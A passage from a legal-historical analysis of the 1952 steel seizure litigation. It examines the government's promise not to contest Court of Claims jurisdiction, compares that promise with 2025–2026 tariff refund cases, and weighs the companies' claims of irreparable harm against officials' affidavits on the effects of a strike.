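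Baldridge had also not promised that the companies would receive any money. He said the government would pay "if they can make a case", and Holtzoff observed that an owner who proved no damage would get one dollar. The companies were more worried about what Sawyer would do that week than about a future lawsuit, but the government would commit itself only on the lawsuit. Bromley asked several times for an assurance that Sawyer would leave wages alone until the courts had ruled, and Baldridge could not give one.

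Bromley complained that Baldridge had "a pretty free hand" in amending the Tort Claims Act, and he doubted that anything Baldridge conceded would bind the government in the Court of Claims. Holtzoff agreed that concessions by the government's agents do not estop it (legally prevent it from changing its position). But he thought Baldridge was senior enough that the Department of Justice would not repudiate what he had said.

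Before discussing the concessions in his opinion, Holtzoff had already concluded that the balance favoured Sawyer, because the companies' managers were still in place and an injunction would in effect have run against the President. He wrote that the concessions "fortified" this conclusion, but he did not rely on Baldridge's word alone, since he also thought that both kinds of suit were available. Still, his listed reasons for refusing the restraining orders included the companies' adequate remedies, one of which was the tort suit.

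### How the promise changed

The government could not defend its suggestion of a tort suit at the next hearing. On 25 April Baldridge told Judge Pine that the companies had an adequate remedy in a suit for just compensation. When Pine asked how they could have a remedy if the taking was illegal, Baldridge referred him to the suggestion about the Tort Claims Act, but he could not answer the cases the companies had cited against it. He said their briefs had reached him about ten minutes before the previous day's session and he had not had time to read them.

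Pine rejected the suggestion, and by May the government had dropped it. In the *Brief for Petitioner*, the government instead promised that, if the courts refused an injunction, it would not argue that an invalid seizure left the Court of Claims without power to hear a compensation suit.

The department may have changed its position in good faith, since its lawyers were working very fast and had found what they thought was a better argument. But the change gave the companies good reason for caution. Holtzoff had been sure that the department would not repudiate Baldridge's concessions, and about a month later the department treated one of them as wrong in its own brief.

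### Why the government thought the promise would hold

The government's lawyers pointed out that the companies would hardly argue in the Court of Claims against their own right to recover. The only danger was that the government or its later lawyers would change their minds. The *Brief for Petitioner* offers *Pewee Coal*, the dispute over the wartime seizure of a coal mine, as proof that the government's commitment was "not an idle promise, but established Government policy". In that case the government had not argued in its defense that the seizure was unauthorized, although it had told the Supreme Court that it had relied on no specific statute.

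The lawyers also drew a legal conclusion from *Pewee Coal*. They described authority, if it mattered at all, as a jurisdictional question, and a court may notice a jurisdictional defect even when neither side raises it. In *Pewee Coal*, the Supreme Court had noticed no such defect and had upheld the award. But in November 1952, in *United States v. L. A. Tucker Truck Lines*, the Court said that an earlier case does not bind it on a jurisdictional question that nobody raised in that case.

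This argument also undermines the promise, because if authority really was a jurisdictional question, the Court of Claims would have had to consider it even if the government did not object.

The government had a better precedent in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931). During the First World War, the Secretary of War requisitioned the output of a power company at Niagara Falls. International Paper, which had a right to some of the water and used it to run its mill, lost that water to electricity production. When it sued for compensation, the government tried several defences and finally argued that Congress had not authorized the Secretary's action.

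In the passage that the brief quotes, Justice Holmes gave "scant consideration to such a repudiation of responsibility". He wrote that "the doubt is rather late", because the government had taken what it needed in wartime and had raised no difficulty until the owner asked for payment.

The government's lawyers expected the Court of Claims to respond to any future change of position in the same way. This was reasonable, because the government would have kept the steel mills by telling three courts that the owners could sue, and denying it afterward would have looked even worse than the conduct that annoyed Holmes.

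But Holmes still relied on legal authority. In the next sentence he accepted as a "sufficient answer" the National Defense Act of 1916, which let the President place compulsory orders with manufacturers in wartime. He also thought that the government would have corrected any technical defect at once if someone had pointed it out at the time. The steel companies had pointed out the defect in Sawyer's authority on the first night, but it was not technical, and Congress did not correct it even when Truman asked. *International Paper* is good authority for not letting the government dispute a power that it roughly had, but it does not help much where Congress had granted no such power.

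### Whether government lawyers could make it

In a footnote in the *Brief for Plaintiff Companies*, the companies replied that lawyers for the United States cannot waive its defences, and that in any case a concession about the law does not bind a court.

The companies cited *Finn v. United States* (1887) for the rule about waiver. The claim in that case had reached the Court of Claims too late. A private defendant who fails to raise a time limit usually loses the benefit of it. The Supreme Court held that the United States does not, because Congress had made the limit a condition of the government's consent to be sued and no official could waive that condition. In *Munro v. United States* (1938), a dispute over a soldier's insurance, the Court held that a local United States attorney could not waive the conditions Congress had placed on such suits. The companies also cited a 1944 appeals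 court decision on the same point.

They cited *Swift & Co. v. Hocking Valley Railway* (1917) and *Estate of Sanford v. Commissioner* (1939) for the rule about concessions. In both cases, the Supreme Court said that the parties' agreement on a question of law did not control its decision.

These cases rest on the principle that parties cannot create federal jurisdiction by consent, because only the Constitution and Congress can confer it. The Attorney General therefore could not extend Congress's consent to be sued by promising not to object, just as the Secretary in *Hooe* could not extend it by occupying a basement.

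The precedents the companies cited did not match their claim exactly, since *Finn* and *Munro* concerned plain statutory conditions and neither involved a taking. The government might have argued that the Tucker Act already gave the Court of Claims power to hear any claim founded on the Constitution, so that Sawyer's authority was only one element of the companies' claim. A defendant can normally choose not to dispute an element. But the government's own brief had called authority jurisdictional. Even if it was not, whether the President could order the seizure was a question of law, and under *Swift* the parties' agreement on such a question does not bind the court.

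So the companies had the stronger legal argument, but the government had better grounds for predicting that they could recover compensation. The Court of Claims might well have awarded it, given that neither side would have disputed the government's authority to seize the mills and given the court's recent remarks about owners whose property the government had kept. Even then, Congress would have had to appropriate money to pay a judgment of that size, as it did for most large judgments until it created a permanent fund in 1956.

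The promise addressed the danger that the government would go back on its word, but the Court of Claims could still follow *Hooe* on its own initiative. The Court of Appeals majority relied on the promise when it stayed Pine's injunctions. Justice Black did not mention it in his opinion for the Supreme Court, and he still doubted that the companies could recover.

### Tariff refunds in 2025 and 2026

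Courts can now hold the government to some promises of this kind through judicial estoppel. Under this rule, a party that persuades a court to accept one position may not later take the opposite one because its interests have changed. The Supreme Court set out the usual considerations in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001): whether the two positions clearly conflict, whether a court accepted the earlier one, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage. The rule protects courts from being misled, so it differs from the estoppel that Holtzoff said did not apply to the government.

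The closest recent parallel to the steel concession arose in a 2025 tariff case. That year President Trump imposed tariffs on goods from most countries under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In May the Court of International Trade held in *V.O.S. Selections v. United States* that the tariffs were unlawful. The government asked for a stay during its appeal, arguing in part that the plaintiffs could safely keep paying because they would get refunds with interest if they won. The appeals court granted the stay.

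Other importers worried about liquidation, Customs' final calculation of the duty on each shipment, because an importer may find it hard to recover the money afterwards. In *AGS Company Automotive Solutions v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a group of importers asked the Court of International Trade to stop Customs from liquidating their shipments. The government told the court that it would not oppose an order to recalculate the duties if the tariffs proved unlawful.

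In December 2025 the trade court refused the injunction. It held that the importers faced no irreparable harm because it could order Customs to recalculate the duties even after liquidation. It added that judicial estoppel would prevent the government from later denying that the court had this power. Holtzoff's reasoning was similar, but he had to trust the Department of Justice to keep its promise, without a rule he could enforce.

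On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the 1977 act did not authorize the tariffs. The majority did not say how or when the government should repay the money, and President Trump suggested that the question could be in litigation for years. On 4 March, in *Atmus Filtration v. United States*, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered Customs to recalculate duties without the tariffs, including for importers who had not sued. Customs answered that its systems could not handle so many shipments at once. Eaton suspended the requirement to comply immediately, and in April Customs opened an electronic system for refund claims.

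The importers did better than a sceptic might have predicted, since the court kept its power to order refunds and used it. But they were not paid promptly despite the government's assurance. They needed another court order and then had to wait for Customs to build a refund system. A small firm short of cash could suffer considerably during the delay, even if it eventually received interest.

The steel companies would have been in a weaker position than the importers. Customs has the amount of an importer's refund on record, but a steel company would have had to prove what the seizure had cost it. More importantly, the trade court first concluded that it had the power to order refunds and then used estoppel to stop the government from arguing otherwise. Estoppel cannot give a court jurisdiction that Congress has withheld. If the Supreme Court had refused the injunction in 1952 because of the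 government's promise, judicial estoppel might have kept the government's lawyers from later denying Sawyer's authority, but the Court of Claims would still have had to decide whether *Hooe* allowed it to award the companies anything.

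## Whether money could repair the companies' harm

A company that was certain of getting paid could still ask for an injunction if money would not make up for its loss. The steel companies said that most of what Sawyer had done, and almost everything he was about to do, would cause them harm that money could not repair. The government's lawyers answered that the seizure had probably not harmed the companies at all, and that any harm it did cause would be financial.

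### The injuries the companies listed

Bethlehem Steel's court papers, printed in the record after United States Steel's *Chronology of Labor Dispute*, contain one of the longer lists of harms. In its complaint of 9 April, Bethlehem alleged that the seizure would disrupt its dealings with customers, give Sawyer access to its trade secrets, take away its right to bargain with its workers, and expose its officers to prosecution if they resisted. R. E. McMath, a vice-president, added in an affidavit that government agents would have no particular reason to look after Bethlehem's customers, and that he expected many of the agents to have no experience running a steel plant.

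McMath swore that Bethlehem had many trade secrets and confidential methods, that the agents would be able to see them, and that there was "grave danger" of the secrets reaching competitors. He did not say what any of the secrets were or who might reveal them. Nine days later Andrew Leith, a vice-president of E. J. Lavino & Company, made the same claim in nearly the same words. Lavino did not make steel; it made furnace linings and a manganese alloy.

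The fear had some basis. Sawyer now controlled firms that competed with one another, and on 11 April he set up an organization in the Department of Commerce to audit and inspect them and to analyse reports on the kinds of steel they made. But neither McMath nor Leith gave any reason to think the department would pass one company's methods to another.

The complaint about management was more concrete. Lewis Parsons, a vice-president of United States Steel, swore that he and his colleagues had to assume that Sawyer might reverse any decision they made, so they could no longer plan on their own responsibility. The company was building the Fairless Works, a huge new plant in Pennsylvania that was about 35 per cent complete in January and due to be substantially finished by the end of the year. The *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* compared the uncertainty over management decisions to a cloud on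 title, a doubtful claim to land that makes the owner's rights unclear. Courts of equity had long removed such claims because no other remedy was complete.

The companies worried most about wages. They said that if Sawyer gave the workers a raise, nobody could take it back when the government returned the mills. John A. Stephens, who ran industrial relations at United States Steel, swore that the company had not made a general wage cut in 15 years and that, unless economic conditions changed, making one would cause a strike or lasting resentment. McMath had seen something similar in the coal industry. Truman seized the soft-coal mines on 21 May 1946, and a week later the Secretary of the Interior signed an agreement with the miners' union, which the owners had to accept to get their mines back.

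Stephens also said a raise would weaken the company in negotiations on other subjects. More than 100 issues were in dispute, and according to press reports he thought reliable, Sawyer meant to deal only with the six on wages and benefits. Stephens had negotiated with the union since 1942 and had never offered to settle one issue separately from the others. The company wanted, for example, more freedom to direct its workforce and to introduce incentive pay. If Sawyer granted the raise, the company would have much less to offer in return.

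The companies also argued that a union shop would permanently change their relations with their workers. They cited *American Federation of Labor v. Watson* (1946), in which the Supreme Court had treated damage to collective bargaining as irreparable. That case concerned the loss of compulsory union membership under a Florida ban on the closed shop, whereas the steel companies were resisting its imposition. Lavino had a further difficulty because one of its plants was in Virginia, where state law prohibited the union shop.

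### The cost of the wage board's recommendations

Stephens calculated what the Wage Stabilization Board's recommendations on pay and benefits would cost United States Steel if Sawyer imposed them in full. His figures, in millions of dollars, were:

| Recommendation | 1952 | 1953 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General wage increase | 79.7 | 101.4 |
| Paid holidays | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Extra pay for evening and night shifts | 4.2 | 5.7 |
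| Longer vacations | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Smaller gap between southern and other wages | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Extra pay for Sunday work | – | 14.9 |
| Total | 100.4 | 141.0 |

These totals include raises for about 58,000 employees outside the main bargaining group, whose pay had usually followed the group's. Without those raises, the cost was $72.5 million in 1952 and $104 million in 1953.

The 1953 total came to 29.8 cents for each hour worked. A ton of steel took about 20 hours of labour, so Stephens put the direct cost at about $6 a ton. He then doubled it to account for the higher cost of goods and services, which gave the industry's figure of $12 a ton. The company had spent almost as much on goods and services as on its employees in each recent year, and Stephens said the two costs had always risen together because other industries followed steel's wage increases and raised their prices. Truman's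 estimate of $4 or $5 a ton was much closer to Stephens's direct cost.

In the *Brief for Petitioner*, the government's lawyers attacked the affidavit. They said nobody knew whether Sawyer would adopt all the recommendations, and that Stephens had not shown that higher steel wages raised prices elsewhere. They also pointed out that on 22 April, the day before he signed the affidavit, Stephens had told a Senate committee that the companies were willing to accept a package worth more than 20 cents an hour. His own average for 1952 was 21.2 cents. If he calculated both figures the same way, the wage order would have cost the company little more that year than it had been prepared to pay, although it had wanted a price increase in return.

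The most damaging point for the companies was that Stephens had put a dollar value on every recommendation except the union shop. The government could therefore cite his affidavit as proof that money could measure the harm from a wage order. The companies needed large figures to show that the harm was serious, but more precise figures made it look less irreparable.

### Why the government thought money was enough

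The government's broadest argument came from eminent domain. Every owner holds property subject to that power, and the Constitution guarantees only just compensation when the property is taken. A family that loses its farm to a reservoir may find the money a poor substitute, but it cannot stop the reservoir for that reason. The steel companies would get the same kind of payment in the Court of Claims as after an ordinary condemnation, so the government argued that they could not call it inadequate just because the mills were unique or the damages hard to assess.

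This argument is a good answer to an owner who objects only that he would rather keep his property. The companies replied that an owner in an organized society might have to accept money when a taking was lawful, but that this gave an official no right to take property unlawfully and leave the owner to sue. The government's argument is also too broad, because it implies that no taking could ever cause irreparable injury. Yet the government itself relied on Brandeis's footnote in *Hurley*, which left open the possibility of an injunction where an owner clearly showed such an injury.

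The government's lawyers dismissed most of the other complaints in one footnote. They called the alleged interference with management, loss of customers, disclosure of trade secrets and damage to plants "wholly speculative, if not imaginary", since Truman's order and Sawyer's instructions left the managers in charge. This was fair about the trade secrets but less fair about management, because the companies were complaining of present uncertainty as well as of what Sawyer might do later. Still, Parsons did not identify any decision that Sawyer had reversed or any contract that the company had lost.

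The government's lawyers wrote that the question of the union shop was vital to the workers, but that a steel company could not sue on their behalf, or claim a legal right to promote a political philosophy as if it were an educational foundation. The board had left the companies and the union to choose among several forms of union security. One of these, the Rand formula, makes workers who do not join the union pay towards its costs. Stephens had claimed that a union shop would make the company less efficient and offend its principles, but he did not estimate the cost of the lost efficiency.

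On wages, the government argued that the companies were ignoring the enormous losses the seizure had saved them, since the union had called a strike and some workers were already leaving when Truman acted. Its lawyers cited *United States v. Sponenbarger* (1939), in which the Supreme Court said that an owner should not be compensated for slight damage from a government project that had brought him great benefits. The landowner in that case, which arose from the same Boeuf Basin flood plan that had threatened Kincaid's farm, recovered nothing.

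Whether the seizure benefited the companies depended on what would have happened without it. A strike hurts both sides, but a company may accept one because it expects a better contract by holding out. Bruce Bromley, Bethlehem's lawyer, told Pine that a strike was not inevitable, since Truman could still ask a court for an 80-day postponement under the Taft-Hartley Act. During those 80 days the men would have worked without the raise.

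The government argued more convincingly that some raise was coming anyway. The contracts had not been thoroughly reviewed since 1947, and the board described its recommendations as a "catch-up" with comparable industries. Once the board had published them, the union was not going to accept a contract with no improvement. So the companies could not reasonably blame Sawyer for the whole cost.

The government's argument about prices was weaker. United States Steel and Armco had complained, in identical words, that the government would not let them raise prices to recover the higher wages. The government took this as an admission that a price increase would compensate for some or all of the loss. It had already offered an increase of about $3 a ton under the Capehart amendment to the Defense Production Act. The Office of Price Stabilization would allow more if the industry's return on investment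 fell below 85 per cent of its level in the best three years from 1946 to 1949. The government's lawyers wrote that the companies really wanted higher profits than the law allowed.

But the companies were entitled to the Capehart increase whether or not Sawyer raised wages, and it was only half of Stephens's estimate of the direct cost. The director of price stabilization had said that he would not approve an increase to cover the board's package, and the government's lawyers were careful not to promise one. They were right that Congress could limit the industry's profits, but a ceiling on prices did not entitle Sawyer to raise the industry's costs until profits fell to the minimum that the price office would allow. Lavino, which made no steel, pointed out that a higher steel price would not help it. Except for two steel producers, its main competitors did not employ members of the Steelworkers'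 union, so a raise would have put it at a disadvantage.

### United States Steel's request to freeze wages

At the hearing on 24 April Theodore Kiendl, for United States Steel, told Pine that for the time being he was asking only for an order forbidding Sawyer to change the terms of employment. Sawyer could stay in possession of the mills until the case was decided. Pine asked whether the order should also freeze the price of steel. Kiendl agreed, and said his company would not take the Capehart increase in the meantime. Bromley wanted "the whole hog", meaning the return of the mills, and would take a wage freeze only as second best. Several other companies agreed with him.

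The government opposed even this limited order. In the *Brief for Petitioner*, its lawyers called the request one-sided because the company would have kept its mills running with little interference, no risk of a strike and no reason to concede anything to the union. They suspected that every company wanted this and that the others had been too embarrassed to ask.

The criticism was largely fair. The union's main way to pressure the companies was to strike, and Kiendl argued that it could not legally do so while the government held the mills. If Sawyer could not raise wages either, the company could wait as long as it liked. Kiendl's offer to hold prices down protected steel buyers but did nothing for the workers. But the Supreme Court put a very similar restriction on Sawyer on 3 May, so the justices evidently did not think it too unfair to use for a month.

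The request also weakened the company's evidence of harm. If United States Steel could tolerate Sawyer in its mills as long as he left wages alone, it was presumably not very worried about its customers, its secrets or his inexperience. Kiendl insisted that he was giving up none of his other claims, and a lawyer may ask for less because he thinks a judge is more likely to grant it. But his choice suggests that the company considered the wage order urgent and thought it could bear the other injuries until the judge had decided the case.

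### *Pewee Coal* and the missing comparison

The Supreme Court had recently considered how much the government owes when it seizes a business and raises the workers' pay. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, the government had held a coal mine from May to October 1943 to avert a national strike. The mine ran at a loss, and the company sued for the full amount. The Court of Claims awarded only $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to the government's operation of the mine. The Supreme Court upheld the award five to four in 1951, nearly eight years after the seizure.

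The five justices in the majority did not all agree on the reason. Justice Black, writing for four of them, thought a government that takes over and runs a business should normally keep the profits and bear the losses, as any other operator would. Justice Reed did not accept that as a general rule for temporary seizures. He voted for the award because the Court of Claims had found the company spent the money "without legal or business necessity". According to the government's steel brief, he felt unable to question this finding because the government had not brought the full record before the Court.

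The four dissenters would have awarded nothing. They adopted the view of a dissenting judge in the Court of Claims, who had noted that the court had not found that the company could have run the mine without granting the same concessions, or found what the company would have lost if the strike had continued. Without those findings, the judge could not say that the government had left the company worse off.

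The government cited the award in the case to show that the Court of Claims could compensate a company for a wage order, and the dissent to show that the steel companies had probably suffered no loss. It added that Black's group had relied largely on the mine's operating loss, and that the steel companies were unlikely to operate at a loss. These arguments were consistent, since the companies could recover any loss they did suffer. But together they made the Court of Claims a less attractive alternative to an injunction, because the companies could expect the government to argue there that it owed them nothing.

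The *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* cited the same disagreement as proof that damages would be guesswork. A court might have to decide whether there would have been a strike, how long it would have lasted and what settlement would have ended it. The damages would depend heavily on the answers. In an invented example, a company has 25,000 workers who each work 40 hours a week. Sawyer holds its mills for ten weeks and raises pay by 20 cents an hour, which costs the company $2 million. A strike would have cost it $400,000 a week in lost profit.

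| What would have happened without the seizure (invented figures) | What that would have cost the company | Loss caused by the seizure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten weeks' work at the old wage | $0 | $2 million |
| A three-week strike, then seven weeks' work at the old wage | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| An immediate settlement for the same 20 cents | $2 million | $0 |

The wage order costs the same $2 million in every row, and Stephens could have calculated that to the dollar. The company's loss is a different figure because it also depends on what would have happened without the seizure. If the seizure prevented a six-week strike that would have cost $2.4 million, it left the company $400,000 better off.

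The later costs are even harder to assign. If the raise stays in place after Sawyer leaves, it costs this company about $10 million a year. A court would have to decide how many years of that cost to blame on Sawyer, and how much of the raise the union would have won anyway. The court could avoid some of these questions by asking what a tenant would have paid to rent the mills for ten weeks. But there was no rental market for large steel companies, and a tenant's offer would also have depended on whether he expected a strike.

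### Bargaining losses, lost profits and goodwill

The companies argued that a calculation of damages would leave out most of the harm. The union had already told the Supreme Court that, once the companies had their mills back, they would have to bargain over the "then current wages and working conditions". Sawyer's terms would therefore be the starting point for the next contract. The companies also feared that labour law would not let them restore the old terms without first negotiating with the union. During the Second World War, the War Labor Board had routinely consulted the owners of seized plants about new working conditions because it recognized that the changes might outlast the seizure.

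The companies' strongest evidence of irreparable injury was that an imposed raise would take away their chance to trade a raise for more control over the work. No later judgment could restore that negotiation. A judge could award money for the lost opportunity, but nobody knows what the union would have conceded. The government could fairly reply that the board had done some of this damage on 20 March. Once a federal agency had recommended a raise of 12½ cents or more, the union would have treated it as a minimum whether or not Sawyer imposed it. But the companies were still free to refuse a recommendation, unlike a raise imposed by Sawyer.

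They also argued that just compensation was never meant to cover everything an owner loses. They cited *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), in which the Supreme Court said that courts in federal condemnation cases exclude evidence of lost profits, damage to goodwill and the cost of moving. If that rule applied to the steel seizure, a company could win in the Court of Claims and still receive nothing for lost customers.

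The companies overstated this point. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the owner, with no other plant, had to stop serving its regular customers. The Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the damage to the business's value. When the government takes property permanently, the owner can usually serve his customers from somewhere else, but the laundry's owner could not, because the government meant to return the plant. The steel companies were in a similar position, so they might have recovered something for lost customers if they could prove they had lost any. They cited *Kimball* in their brief, but only for the general point that owners sometimes have to accept money.

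The decision did not help them with the bargaining losses. A buyer would pay for a laundry's customers because of the business they are likely to bring, but nobody could buy a steel company's position in one round of wage negotiations.

### What Holtzoff, Pine and Black found

Holtzoff thought the question of irreparable damage was vital and found none on 9 April. Each company's president and his staff were still in control. Holtzoff accepted that Sawyer might later replace the managers or take over labour relations, but did not think that possibility was enough. If it became real, he said, the companies could apply again.

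The threat soon became more definite. On 12 April Sawyer announced that he would not consider changing the terms of employment while the companies and the union were still negotiating. The talks ended on 15 April, and he said he would proceed "promptly but not precipitately". On 18 April he said he would take up the question early the next week, and on 20 April he told a television audience, "There will certainly be some wage increases granted." So when Pine heard the case on 24 and 25 April, the companies could point to a specific change that Sawyer had publicly promised. Pine could therefore disagree with Holtzoff's conclusion without thinking it had been wrong at the time.

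Pine himself said only, in a single sentence, that money would be inadequate, and the government complained that he gave no reasoning and referred to no evidence. The government also had a fair complaint about the procedure, because United States Steel had filed the Stephens affidavit on the day of the hearing and the government's lawyers did not get a copy until the lunch recess. They said they were ready to dispute many of the companies' statements and asked for a trial if the Supreme Court would not dismiss the cases outright. Pine had thought a trial would make no difference, because nothing in it could change his view that the seizure was illegal. A trial might have made no difference to the question of the President's power, but it could have tested Stephens's figures.

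The Supreme Court did not send the case back for one. Black wrote that the seizure and operation of these businesses were bound to cause many present and future damages that would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement". He did not say which damages he meant or mention the Stephens affidavit, *Pewee Coal* or any of the government's answers. But he had written the leading opinion in *Pewee* a year earlier, so he knew how much trouble the courts had taken over a sum of $2,241.26. His reference to future damages also fits the companies' argument that the effects of a wage order would last long after the mills were returned.

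### Whether losses that are hard to measure should count as irreparable

The strongest reason to doubt Black's approach is that courts often award damages for uncertain losses. Juries award money for pain, and judges estimate the profits a business would have made if a competitor had obeyed the law. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court said that a wrongdoer could not escape paying damages merely because the amount was uncertain, as long as the plaintiff had certainly suffered some damage. If a loss that was hard to measure always justified an injunction, the owner of almost any operating business could stop the government from taking it, even when the only dispute was over procedure.

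The government treated the harms from the loss of trade secrets and from the wage order as speculation, but they were uncertain in different ways. Nobody could say whether any trade secrets would be lost. Losing one to a competitor would have been irreparable, but the companies had no evidence that this was likely. The harm from the wage order was close to certain by late April, though its size was still uncertain. A court has good reason to refuse an injunction against a harm that will probably never occur, but that reason does not apply to a harm that is about to occur and that nobody will be able to price afterwards.

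It also matters who bears the risk of error. In the Court of Claims a company would have had to prove its loss, and the four dissenters in *Pewee* would have given it nothing unless it could show what would have happened without the seizure. Sawyer's action would have made that impossible to know, yet the company would have gone uncompensated. *Story Parchment* puts that risk on the wrongdoer, but the government was offering a suit for compensation in which it admitted no wrong. Much of the difficulty would have disappeared if the government had promised to pay the full cost of any wage order, without deducting what the companies might have lost in a strike, but it promised only not to dispute the Court of Claims' power to hear the case.

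Given the evidence the companies had filed, Black's conclusion was reasonable for the wage order and the bargaining that would follow, but hard to justify for the customers and the trade secrets. An injunction limited to the terms of employment would have prevented nearly all the harm that the companies had shown to be both likely and hard to measure. A court needed a further reason to order Sawyer out of the mills altogether, namely that he had no right to be there.

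## Weighing the companies' harm against a steel shutdown

The government also argued that the court should leave Sawyer in control of the mills even if the companies stood to lose something that money could not replace. Its lawyers said that an injunction would bring on a strike, which would hurt the country far more than the seizure was hurting the companies. A court that accepts this argument can agree that the defendant is harming the plaintiff and that only an injunction would fully remedy the harm, and still refuse one because it would do too much harm to other people.

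### The passage from *Yakus*

Courts had refused injunctions on similar grounds before. In *Harrisonville v. W. S. Dickey Clay Manufacturing Co.* (1933), which the *Brief for Petitioner* cites, a Missouri town was polluting a creek in the company's pasture with sewage. The Supreme Court let the town pay damages instead of ordering it to stop, because a better treatment plant would have cost far more than the damage to the land.

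The government relied mainly on *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A jury had convicted Albert Yakus of selling beef above the wartime price ceiling. Congress had forbidden courts to suspend a ceiling during a legal challenge, and Yakus argued that this denied him due process. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because judges already had discretion to refuse such relief. In the passage Edgerton and colleagues later quoted, the Court said that judges balance the possible injuries to both sides even in a private lawsuit. If an injunction would damage a public interest in a way no bond could compensate, a judge "may in the public interest withhold relief until a final determination" of the case, even if the delay is hard on the plaintiff.

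The reference to a bond helped the government's case because no realistic bond, let alone Pine's $100, could have made up for a shortage of shells.

The companies answered that the passage was only a remark that had not decided the case. In *Yakus*, moreover, Congress had already weighed the public interest and decided that price ceilings should stay in force during a challenge, whereas no statute required the courts to leave Sawyer in control of the steel mills.

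The passage also concerns a delay, but the government wanted the Supreme Court to dismiss the companies' suits. Its lawyers argued that the same balancing applied to permanent injunctions. If the Court had agreed, Sawyer could have kept the mills for as long as the emergency lasted without any court deciding whether he had a right to them. *Harrisonville* does support refusing an injunction permanently, but nobody in that case questioned the town's authority to run a sewage plant.

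### What the officials swore

Eight officials described the effects of a shutdown in affidavits reprinted in the Supreme Court record. Henry Fowler ran the National Production Authority, which allocated scarce materials. He swore that the industry had shipped about 6.4 million tons of iron and steel products in February 1952, and estimated that 936,000 tons, nearly 15 per cent, had gone directly to the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission. He expected a strike to cut total supply by about 90 per cent. At February's rate, that would have left about 640,000 tons a month, less than those two agencies alone were taking, and not necessarily in the shapes and alloys they needed.

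Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, said the military depended much more on some kinds of steel than on others. Guns, tanks, planes, ships and ammunition took 13.5 per cent of the country's carbon steel, but 36.6 per cent of its alloy steel, 32.4 per cent of its stainless steel and 84 per cent of its "super alloy" steel. Ammunition took 35 per cent of one form of steel, and 80 per cent of that ammunition went to Korea. Lovett wrote that the army was holding the line there "with ammunition and not with the lives of our troops". Truce talks were under way, but heavy fighting could resume at any time, and he thought a prolonged stoppage would be catastrophic.

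Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was worried about the plants the commission was building at Savannah River, Paducah and Fernald to make material for atomic weapons. Construction had already lost time, stocks of steel at the sites were abnormally low, and Fowler's agency was issuing special directives every day to speed up particular orders. Dean thought any interruption would probably delay the plants, and that a long one would cause delays the commission could never make up.

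Fowler gave the most specific predictions about timing. He expected production of certain types of ammunition to slow immediately. Engine and turbine makers were working at full capacity, so they might lose a month's production from one week without steel. Makers of military electronics would lose output permanently after about a week, because they had no spare capacity for final assembly and testing. He believed an eight-week stoppage would paralyse production of nearly all weapons containing steel.

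Sawyer swore an affidavit of his own, although he was the defendant. He estimated what a strike would do to the road-building programme, which had steel for 370,000 feet of bridges and 6,000 miles of highway that quarter:

| Length of strike | Loss of bridges (feet) | Loss of highway (miles) | Loss of work on highway projects (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 days | 96,000 | 1,500 | 6.5 million |
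| 20 days | 149,000 | 2,280 | 9.9 million |
| 30 days | 196,000 | 2,950 | 12.7 million |

He added that the government's current programme included 98 ocean-going ships and that the shipyards had enough steel to finish only 21. Another 39 needed deliveries that quarter. Other officials predicted trouble for gas pipelines, power stations, coal mines and grain storage.

This was serious evidence, and the government stressed that the companies had not contradicted it. But the officials were less certain, and less consistent with one another, than the brief suggests. Fowler admitted that he lacked complete information about manufacturers' stocks, that many manufacturers could keep going for a while, and that he did not know which products the mills still working could supply. In his road estimates, Sawyer assumed that the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission would probably get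 all the steel they required that quarter and that other users would bear the losses. That is hard to reconcile with Lovett's prediction of an immediate and serious fall in weapons production, though both could have been right if the military got enough steel overall but lacked a few special alloys. Lovett said national security prevented him from publishing a breakdown by weapon, so a judge could not easily check this.

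A judge also had to know whether an injunction would lead to a shutdown and whether anyone could prevent or shorten it. Pine concentrated on those questions.

### Pine's answer

Pine doubted that he had to balance the harms once he had found the seizure illegal, but he did so in case he was wrong. Without disputing the officials' figures, he assumed that a strike would be as disastrous as they said and considered what else would have to go wrong before one happened.

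He wrote that the disaster depended on the steelworkers striking despite the damage to the country's defence. This was his weakest point, because the union had already called a strike once and nothing had since made the workers more content with their old wages. They walked out as soon as they heard about Pine's ruling.

The predicted disaster also depended on the Taft-Hartley Act failing, and nobody had tried it in this dispute. Even if Truman was right that using the act would have shut the mills for a week or two, a shutdown that short would have done much less harm than the eight weeks Fowler feared. But the act could only postpone a strike, and Pine did not say what would happen if the companies and the union still disagreed after the 80 days.

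Finally, Congress would have to do nothing. Pine refused to assume that it would fail in its duty to protect the country. The evidence on whether Congress would act was mixed. Senator Wayne Morse had introduced a bill on 9 April to create a general procedure for seizures. A week later he introduced another, which would have returned the mills to owners who accepted the wage board's recommendations and let Sawyer impose them on the rest. But between 22 and 29 April the Senate voted to amend three spending bills to bar the government from using the money for seizures Congress had not authorized. Truman had told the Senate on 21 April that Congress was free to reject his action, but should then pass something constructive.

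Pine was too optimistic if he expected Congress to end the dispute quickly. His argument is stronger if Congress was also entitled to do nothing. Legislators might prefer risking a strike to letting the government run the mills, and it is not obvious why a judge assessing the public interest should treat that choice as a failure.

Pine concluded that the balance favoured the companies. He also thought that a strike, even "with all its awful results", would injure the public less than "a timorous judicial recognition" of some basis for unlimited executive power. He considered that recognition implicit in refusing the injunction.

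The government could hardly object to Pine counting the rule of law as a public interest, since its own brief quoted *Virginian Railway Co. v. System Federation* (1937), in which the Supreme Court said that courts may go further "both to give and withhold relief" when the public interest is at stake. But Pine's argument makes the balancing nearly pointless. If every illegal seizure does more harm than the worst strike, a judge who has found a seizure illegal has nothing left to weigh. It is also doubtful that refusing an injunction recognizes any power, since Holtzoff had refused to intervene on 9 April and left the question of presidential power open.

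### The Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court's condition

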